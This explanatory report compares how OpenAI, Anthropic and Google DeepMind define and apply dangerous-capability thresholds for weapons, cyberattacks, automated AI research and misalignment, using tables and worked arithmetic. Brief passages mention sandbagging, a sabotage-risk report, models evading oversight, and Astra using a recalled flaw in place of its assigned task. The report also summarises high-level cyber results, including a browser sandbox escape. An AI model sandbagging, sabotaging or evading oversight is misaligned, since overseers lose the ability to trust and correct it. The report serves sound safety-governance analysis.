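# Comparing Dangerous Capability Findings Across AI Developers' Risk Scales

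## The three risk scales and what a comparison requires

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their AI models for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Each company grades the results on its own scale. OpenAI uses Preparedness levels, Anthropic uses capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. The companies wrote these scales to govern their own decisions, chiefly about when to add safeguards, but outsiders often want to use them to learn which company's model is the most dangerous.

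OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report dangerous capabilities against different thresholds, which makes their findings hard to compare. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 9 November, Anthropic issued the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company does not consider this model to have met its threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain", as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The next day, Anthropic amended its investor prospectus and declared the same threshold met, based on what it expects of future models, not what it has observed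 in current ones. Google DeepMind instead reports whether a Gemini model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's verdicts don't show whether Astra is more capable of harm than Mythos 5.2, because they answer different questions. OpenAI's verdict is a yes about breaking into computers. Anthropic's is an uncertain no about speeding up AI research, to which it added a yes about the company's future a day later.

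Anthropic has a stake in such comparisons because two promises in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on a judgement about what other companies' models can do. The company promises to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors in building a very capable model, and to match their risk reduction if it has strong evidence that they can contain such models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to make that judgement.

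### From a test score to a safeguard

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that a person, or the model acting alone, would need to do to cause severe harm. In some evaluations, the model answers questions that biologists have written about the practical steps of weapons work, and testers compare its answers with those of experts. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline of other resources, such as a search engine. For cyberattacks, testers can put the model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which it attempts a multi-step attack. Developers can use several kinds of evaluation on one model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested how far the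 model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

To interpret the scores from these evaluations, a developer needs a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI model to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm by those routes. The resulting threshold describes a change in the world, such as someone with a basic background now being able to make a known biological weapon, whereas an evaluation measures performance on a set of tasks. No formula can determine from task performance whether a model has reached the threshold, so people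 inside the company have to judge.

Their judgement matters more as models improve, because many tests become saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests, arguing that such tests can miss new risks or set off the alarm too early. However, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, emphasise quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the twelve companies in the survey.

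After making this judgement, the company issues a designation, a formal statement that a model has reached a given level or will be treated as if it had. Each company ties safeguards to the designation differently. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. When a model reaches a relevant CCL, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching the model outside the company. A safety case is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For its most advanced thresholds on AI research, Google DeepMind also conducts this review for large deployments inside the company.

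Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm that the model did not need stronger safeguards still. Anthropic moved to written arguments in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains after its safeguards.

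"Dangerous" can refer to what a model is able to do or to the risk that remains once safeguards are running. Google DeepMind defines a CCL by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", and OpenAI's levels also describe ability. A model can therefore sit at a high level and pose little danger to the public, because few people have access to it or because its filters work. A weaker model with poor filters could pose a greater danger. The scales rate only ability, and even those ratings are hard to compare across developers.

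### What each label names

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, and nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds.

Anthropic's scale has changed the most, and many readers misunderstand its best-known label, the AI Safety Level (ASL). The term originally described both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 Anthropic narrowed it to safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In its February 2026 rewrite, it also stopped writing fixed lists of future controls, which it had found "overly rigid". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8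 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, still uses ASL numbers, but only to name the protections Anthropic maintains for existing models. Thresholds such as CB-1, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones, now describe what a model can do. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for CB-1 and to apply protections at least as strong to more uses for CB-2. Crossing CB-2 therefore need not raise the ASL number, and "ASL-3" alone does not show which of the two thresholds a model has crossed.

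OpenAI's label does describe a model's ability. OpenAI (2023) released its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023 and described it as a living document for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. Under that version, OpenAI could rate a model "medium", as it did with o1-preview for biological threats. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and has two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means abilities that open unprecedented new routes to it.

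OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later the company still judged Astra by version 2, introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 18 November it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release. No third version appears to have been public by then, although one may exist that has drawn little notice.

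Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like OpenAI's levels, its CCLs rate ability. They fall into three sets: misuse by people, research that accelerates AI itself, and misalignment, where a model acts against its operators' wishes. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation with the third version in September 2025. Harmful manipulation here means the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some areas. These sit below the CCLs and prompt the company to assess less extreme risks earlier.

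Regulators have so far asked companies to have a scale without prescribing a common one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to explain how it meets these requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. These requirements therefore give each scale more weight but do little to make the scales more alike.

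### Four conditions

Two verdicts from different companies can stand side by side if four conditions hold:

1. Both describe the same capability.
2. Both place the cut-off at the same height.
3. Both companies tested with comparable effort.
4. Both companies decide in the same way when the evidence is uncertain.

Comparing the Astra verdict with Anthropic's findings already fails on the capability described, because Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Its rows cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. However good a Claude model may be at breaking into networks, it has no formal grade under Anthropic's thresholds to compare with "Critical". Google DeepMind does have a cyber CCL, but it also has one for manipulation, which OpenAI does not track.

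Two companies that name the same danger may still set different thresholds for it. For biological threats, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Each company has two levels, High and Critical at OpenAI and TCL and CCL at Google DeepMind, but the general definitions suggest that the two lower levels don't correspond, and neither do the two upper ones. A CCL marks a heightened risk of severe harm, which seems much closer to High than to Critical, while a TCL concerns less extreme risks than a CCL.

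Testing effort is harder to see from outside. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test by giving it tools, better prompts, more computing power and repeated attempts, and by removing its refusals. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Errors in testing mostly understate a model's ability, because a model that fails a dangerous task may have had too little help, while completing the task in a sound test shows the ability. A model tested thoroughly can therefore look more dangerous than an equally capable model that another company tested lightly.

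A comparison must also account for each company's rule for doubtful cases, which are now common at the top of the scales. A company may make a precautionary designation, assigning the level because it cannot rule the capability out, or it may wait for positive evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary, and it made the designation only after further evaluations. Six months earlier Anthropic had faced a similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed its threshold for AI research. It determined that the model did not, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective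 than it would like. Despite that determination, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

In both cases the company acted on its doubt without yet declaring the threshold crossed, which the formal labels alone would not have shown. Some thresholds also depend on forecasts. Anthropic counts its AI research threshold as met if it observes *or expects* progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. It could therefore declare the threshold met in November based on models it had not yet built.

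### Ordered categories

Even with perfect tests, the form of the scales would limit what anyone could conclude. Their levels are ordered categories, like small, medium and large. Critical is above High, and a CCL is above a TCL in the same area, but the scales don't define how far apart the levels are. Nobody can say, then, that the step up to Critical is as large as the step up to High. Because there is no level above Critical, two models with that rating could differ enormously.

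Labels from two different scales are not enough even to rank two models. Suppose, generously, that cyberattack ability lies along a single line, with OpenAI's High beginning at point *h* and Google DeepMind's cyber CCL at point *g*. If OpenAI rates model A High, A's ability is at least *h*. If Google DeepMind finds that model B has not reached the CCL, B's ability is less than *g*. It follows that A is the more capable attacker only if *h* is at least as high as *g*, because then A ≥ *h* ≥ *g* > B. If *g* is higher, B may lie below A or above it, and the labels will be the same in either case. Neither company publishes its cut-off as a point on a shared measure, so the labels alone cannot establish which model is more capable. A precautionary High rating weakens the inference further, because it means only that A's ability may be at least *h*.

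Ranking two verdicts is safer within one company's scale, provided that they concern the same area and the same version of the framework. Anthropic, for example, revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. The July revision specified that AI progress at a constant or slowing rate would not meet the research threshold, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic therefore applied different criteria under the same heading to two Claude models it assessed in March and August.

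## What the threshold texts say, domain by domain

The wording of two companies' thresholds determines whether they describe the same capability at the same level. A misuse threshold usually specifies an actor the model would help, a harm, and a baseline for measuring that help. Some thresholds are ability thresholds, which describe what the model can do or help someone do, while others are outcome thresholds, which describe what would follow in the world, such as more expected harm from cyberattacks.

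OpenAI's wording below comes from version 2 of its framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces it. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its policy, and Google DeepMind's from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Decisive wording | Actor helped | Harm | Baseline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
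| Anthropic CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated | Ability |
| OpenAI High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Ability |
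| Google DeepMind TCL | "significant but not severe harm" | Low to medium resourced actors | A material risk of attacks on that scale | A world without generative AI | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind CCL | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Low to medium resourced actors | Severe harm | A world without generative AI | Outcome |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Ability |
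| OpenAI Critical | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A novel threat, or unaided production of a regulated one | None stated | Ability |

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's CCL, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1, are roughly equivalent. They concede that the agreement is only in the texts. They also had to infer the skill of the actor in Google DeepMind's threshold, because the company mentions the actor's resources but not their expertise.

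They seem to be right about the central case, in which a biology graduate wants to make a known pathogen that could kill a great many people and would fail without the model. A model that gets this person all the way to a usable weapon meets CB-1 and High, and probably the CCL as well.

Outside that case, the thresholds differ. A trained virologist working alone with little money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice, so a model that helped only people like her could reach the CCL but not the other two thresholds. Anthropic requires help with deploying the weapon as well as with creating or obtaining it, whereas OpenAI requires only help with creating it. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it could therefore meet High but not CB-1. The thresholds also differ in the scale of harm they cover. A known chemical agent that could kill a few dozen people is a "known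 threat" under High, unless OpenAI reads its general concern with severe harm into the threshold. It hardly has catastrophic potential in Anthropic's sense, and on Google DeepMind's scale it would seem to belong under the TCL.

None of the three thresholds quantifies the harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any legal definition. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues report that even Anthropic conceded, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. So although the three companies have much the same scenario in mind for the lower tier, a model close to the line could pass one company's threshold but not another's.

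The choice of baseline alone can also change a verdict. Suppose that one novice in a hundred could make a certain agent with the tools of 2021, four in a hundred with the best AI models of 2023, and six in a hundred with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only two over the 2023 baseline. A company that regards three points as "meaningful" would call the increase meaningful only if it used the 2021 baseline. Anthropic applies its 2023 baseline only to CB-2, and the wording of CB-1 doesn't indicate which baseline it would use there.

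OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines look closer to each other, since few people used chatbots in 2021. But OpenAI's baseline is fixed at that date, while Google DeepMind's, a world without generative AI, changes as other technology does. If DNA synthesis becomes cheaper or laboratory robots improve, that world becomes more dangerous, and a model may add less or more to the danger, depending on how well it works with the new equipment. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a TCL or CCL, Google may also consider what other public models can do and how weak their safeguards are. A rival's poorly guarded model can thus make a release more acceptable, though it doesn't change whether Google's model has reached the level.

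### Why the upper biological thresholds do not match

Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical. Its TCL and CCL both concern low to medium resourced actors and differ in the scale of harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic scales move from novices and known agents to experts or well-funded teams and novel agents. Google DeepMind has no separate level for a team of experts designing a new pathogen, though the harm the team caused might count towards the CCL if its resources were modest.

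CB-2 and Critical are more alike, but they differ in what a model must be able to do. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets it if the team could use the model to take a weapon from design through to dissemination, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires only that a model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A model that could greatly help one of those specialists but not replace them would plausibly be Critical and fall short of CB-2.

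OpenAI has a second route to Critical, which Anthropic lacks. A model qualifies if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Because many regulated pathogens are well known, a model that ran an automated laboratory and produced one of them would be Critical without having designed anything new. CB-2 would not cover that model.

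Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, one of two threshold changes covered in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors with weapons whose damage might far exceed that of COVID-19. The new wording requires much more help from the model but somewhat less harm from the weapon. The model must now functionally substitute for scarce expertise, and the weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

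The first change has affected Anthropic's findings. In April, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help on a very literal reading of the old wording, but it said this reading did not fit the risks it was concerned about. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it reported that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may express the original concern better, but "CB-2 not crossed" is a different finding in August than it was in April, and neither finding rules out that a model gives an expert team considerable help.

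### Cyberattacks

| Threshold | Decisive wording | Actor helped | Harm | Baseline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None stated | Ability |
| OpenAI Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | At most someone who sets a high-level goal | Exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | None stated | Ability |
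| Google DeepMind CCL | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Not specified | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Outcome |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – | – |

A zero-day exploit is a method of attacking software through a flaw that its maker does not know about and so has had no chance to fix.

Anthropic once planned to have a cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, it listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed investigation, saying it did not yet know where to set the threshold. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling the matter. Anthropic did not restore it in any of the four revisions from April to July.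 In version 3.0, Anthropic also presented its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, so the omission affects its advice to other developers as well as its own commitments.

Google DeepMind's cyber wording did not change between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The company defined TCLs for CBRN weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattacks, though it may add more TCLs later. The only threshold below the cyber CCL is an alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets so that it notices a model approaching the CCL before the next full assessment.

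OpenAI has described its Critical level in two slightly different ways. Its framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems, developed "without human intervention". When OpenAI explained in September 2026 what the level meant for Astra, it described well-protected systems and work done without a person guiding each step. A model that needs occasional human correction fits the later description better. OpenAI may only have been restating its technical definition in plain language, but a reader who wants to apply the same standard to another company's model has to choose between the two descriptions.

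Anterola and colleagues judge that High and Google DeepMind's CCL describe roughly the same harm, and that Critical has no equivalent at either of the other companies. They also observe that a model could meet High without reaching the CCL, because High describes an ability while the CCL describes an outcome.

Suppose that without generative AI, criminals make 1,000 serious attempts on companies each year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. Then a developer builds a model that can break into a reasonably hardened network from start to finish, which is enough for High. If few criminals know how to turn access into money, and defenders repair flaws quickly, attempts might rise to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 percent. The 36 successes would cause $360 million of damage, $160 million more than before. If "severe" began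 at $1 billion, a figure that Google DeepMind doesn't give, the model would miss the CCL. If attempts rose to 5,000 at the same success rate, 150 successes would cause $1.5 billion of damage, $1.3 billion more than before, and the model would reach the CCL with no change in its ability.

The number of attackers and the state of the defences explain the difference. Safeguards can't, because Google DeepMind defines CCLs without mitigations. A model can also reach the CCL without reaching High. One that wrote excellent deceptive emails but could neither attack a network by itself nor find new flaws might miss High, yet still cause severe additional harm if thousands of gangs used it to get ransomware into hospitals. So neither threshold implies the other. The CCL also can't have a fixed place on a scale of rising ability, because the ability needed for severe harm depends on conditions outside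 the model.

### Automated AI research

In the thresholds for AI research, the model helps the developer rather than an outside actor, and the harm is indirect. Anthropic worries that faster AI research would make all the other threats develop very quickly. Google DeepMind worries that it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

| Threshold | Decisive wording | Baseline | Type |
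|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Ability, judged by its effect on staff |
| OpenAI Critical, by ability | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Human scientists | Ability |
| OpenAI Critical, by speed | A new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time", sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Outcome |
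| Anthropic, by substitution | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Competitive cost, within a factor of five | Ability |
| Anthropic, by speed | "double the rate of progress", observed or expected | Progress without significant AI contributions | Outcome or forecast |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Historical rates | Outcome |
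| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Approximately comparable total cost | Ability |

The ability thresholds look similar, but a model could meet one without meeting another. A model that could replace the research staff at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but probably not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no cost condition. OpenAI's High threshold is far lower than any of these, since it describes a model that acts as a good assistant to each researcher rather than replacing them.

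Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, so a very capable model that nobody had yet used for research would not reach it. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models at the automation level than at the acceleration level, which suggests that it regards automation as the higher level.

#### Converting OpenAI's speed test into Anthropic's

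Anthropic's speed test requires progress to double, and OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up. Anterola and colleagues argue in Appendix A of their paper that the two can still require the same amount of progress beyond what the old trend would have produced over the same period.

A year at double speed produces two years' worth of progress, and three months at five times the speed produces 15 months' worth. Either way, the company ends up one year ahead of the trend.

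To put this generally, let *r* be the normal rate of progress per year, and let OpenAI's speed-up last *m* months. If capability grows in a straight line, the added progress is the extra speed multiplied by the time:

- Anthropic: (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*
- OpenAI: (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *rm*/3

The two are equal when *m* = 3. If capability grows exponentially, it is multiplied by e^(rate × time), and the added progress is the ratio of capability on the faster path to capability on the trend. That ratio is e^*r* for Anthropic and e^(*rm*/3) for OpenAI, so the two are again equal at three months.

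In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold increase in all. At double that rate, the company makes two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which puts it nine times ahead of the trend (81/9). At five times the normal rate, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, an increase of about 15.6-fold (9^1.25) compared with about 1.7-fold (9^0.25) on the trend, so it is again nine times ahead.

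The arithmetic is right, but the equivalence depends on several assumptions, including that "several months" in OpenAI's text means three. If it means two, the fivefold speed-up adds eight months of progress, and if it means six, two years.

The paper also assumes that both companies start from the same normal rate. OpenAI compares with 2024, while the paper takes Anthropic's comparison period to be 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was one and a half times as fast as Anthropic's baseline, OpenAI's test requires 7.5 times Anthropic's normal rate. By Anthropic's measure, three months at that speed add 19.5 months of progress beyond the usual three, and the two thresholds no longer agree. The paper uses version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic changed the comparison in July 2026. The doubled rate must now exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions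 and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. This may bring the baseline closer to OpenAI's, depending on how fast progress was in 2024.

The conversion's weakest assumption seems to be that Anthropic requires the doubling to last for a year on average. Anthropic explains double the rate as two years of baseline progress in one year, but this defines a speed, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres per hour without driving for an hour. The policy sets no minimum period, and an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. If Anthropic declared the threshold met after three months of doubled progress, the company would be only three months ahead of the trend, a quarter of what the conversion assumes.

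Two thresholds that require the same added progress can still give different results for a particular company. If a company triples its rate of progress for six months, it gains 12 months on the trend, exactly the amount in the conversion. That meets Anthropic's speed condition, which requires a doubling, but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. The paper proposing a common floor bases it on OpenAI's test because it accepts that this test requires a more advanced model.

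The conversion also leaves out Anthropic's requirements that the speed-up not come from more staff or more computing power and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. It does not apply to the other routes either. A company could cross Critical with a superhuman research agent, or Anthropic's threshold by replacing its researchers, before anyone had measured faster progress. Anterola and colleagues call Google DeepMind's acceleration level compatible with the fivefold test because "substantially" has no fixed meaning, but for the same reason it is equally compatible with a twofold or tenfold test.

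### Dangers that only some scales cover

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High, Critical | CB-1, CB-2 | TCL, CCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | None | Same TCL and CCL |
| Cyberattacks | High, Critical | None | CCL |
| Automated AI research | High, Critical | One threshold | Two CCLs |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Exploratory CCL |
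| AI acting against its operators | Under research | One threshold | TCL |

"Under research" refers to OpenAI's Research Categories, which are areas it studies but has not set thresholds for. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, sandbagging (a model underperforming on tests of its abilities), and a model undermining its developer's safeguards. Anthropic covered nuclear and radiological weapons in version 2.2, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones.

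Both thresholds on AI acting against its operators are easy to reach, because the company only needs to be unable to dismiss the danger. Google DeepMind's TCL applies when a model is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's applies when AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, but only if people rely heavily on those systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold at a company that uses it everywhere but not at one that uses it for a few small jobs.

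In version 3.0, Google DeepMind sketched two levels for misalignment. The higher one applied when even monitoring the model's outputs could not rule out a serious loss of control. In version 3.1, the lower level became the TCL, with almost the same wording. The next levels up are now the CCLs for AI research, at which Google DeepMind expects the risks of misalignment to become severe.

Google calls research on harmful manipulation nascent and its own threshold exploratory, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such threshold, so a finding that a Gemini model has not reached this CCL cannot be used to compare it with a GPT or Claude model.

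### Twelve policies, and what "High" means in them

In December 2025, METR counted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* how many of the twelve companies' policies contained each of these elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Measures when deploying a model | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
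| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 |

Three policies, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds. Five policies, including those of xAI and Magic, had no commitment to elicitation. This is a problem for xAI and Magic because both rely on benchmark scores, and a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if nobody tried hard to elicit it.

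METR counted only whether an element was present, so its count doesn't show how strict the element was. OpenAI's detailed cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind's single sentence count the same. Some entries are also out of date. The Anthropic entry is based on version 2.2, which listed cyber operations among the dangers it covered and included commitments on halting that Anthropic has since rewritten.

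The level names in four more of these policies are a poor guide to their thresholds. At Microsoft, a model is High if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing and delivering a novel CBRN weapon, whereas OpenAI's High concerns novices and known threats, and only its Critical covers novel ones. A model crosses Amazon's single "Critical Capability Threshold" if it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, which is much closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Meta defines its levels by how far a model helps to bring about particular catastrophic scenarios, and reserves "critical" for models that would uniquely enable one. xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark, so a very capable model with good refusals could pass while a much weaker one that answered everything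 could fail.

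## What the developers' verdicts show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually give a reason for their verdicts when they apply their thresholds to a model. The table groups the main verdicts from May 2025 to November 2026 by whether the developer says it saw the capability, could not rule it out, or ruled it out.

| Date | Model | Verdict | Ground | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, provisionally | Tests could not exclude dangerous help with weapons | Not ruled out |
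| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Not ruled out |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Not ruled out |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below CBRN uplift level 1 and all other CCLs | Answers too incomplete to help the relevant actors significantly | Ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Not ruled out |
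| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold | Company judgement, with doubts | Ruled out, with doubts |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Found unknown flaws and built working attacks | Shown |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology | Three of four tests above OpenAI's marks | Not ruled out |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts | CB-1 uncertain, CB-2 ruled out |
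| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | May be approaching the cyber and biology CCLs | Large improvement on earlier Gemini models | Not ruled out |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | Hundreds of previously unknown flaws found | Shown |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the AI research threshold | Company judgement, with doubts | Ruled out, with doubts |

Only the two Critical ratings, both for cyberattacks, are based on a capability that OpenAI says it has seen. The biology ratings are mostly precautions. Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest to classify. Its CB-1 rating is closer to a precaution than to a finding of demonstrated capability, unless Anthropic has since resolved the doubt about CB-1 that it acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

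Anthropic's November declaration on AI research doesn't fit any of these groups because it is a forecast about future models, which no test of an existing model could confirm or rule out.

### Capabilities that OpenAI says it has seen

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

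Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI says Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is much better evidence than a score on a set of questions, but deciding whether it meets the threshold still takes judgement. One route to Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and these examples come from one browser and one operating system. Another internal test covered more software. Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Nearly all 22 could be attacked only through flaws that were not yet public. However, OpenAI doesn't rely on that kind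 of software as its main line of defence, so the results don't establish how Astra would do against many well-defended systems.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber lower, at High, despite a similar result. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two unknown V8 flaws that an attacker could chain together to escape Chrome's sandbox. Astra may have received a higher rating because it needed less help, since OpenAI's wording for Critical excludes human intervention. A list of the flaws each model found would not show how much help it needed.

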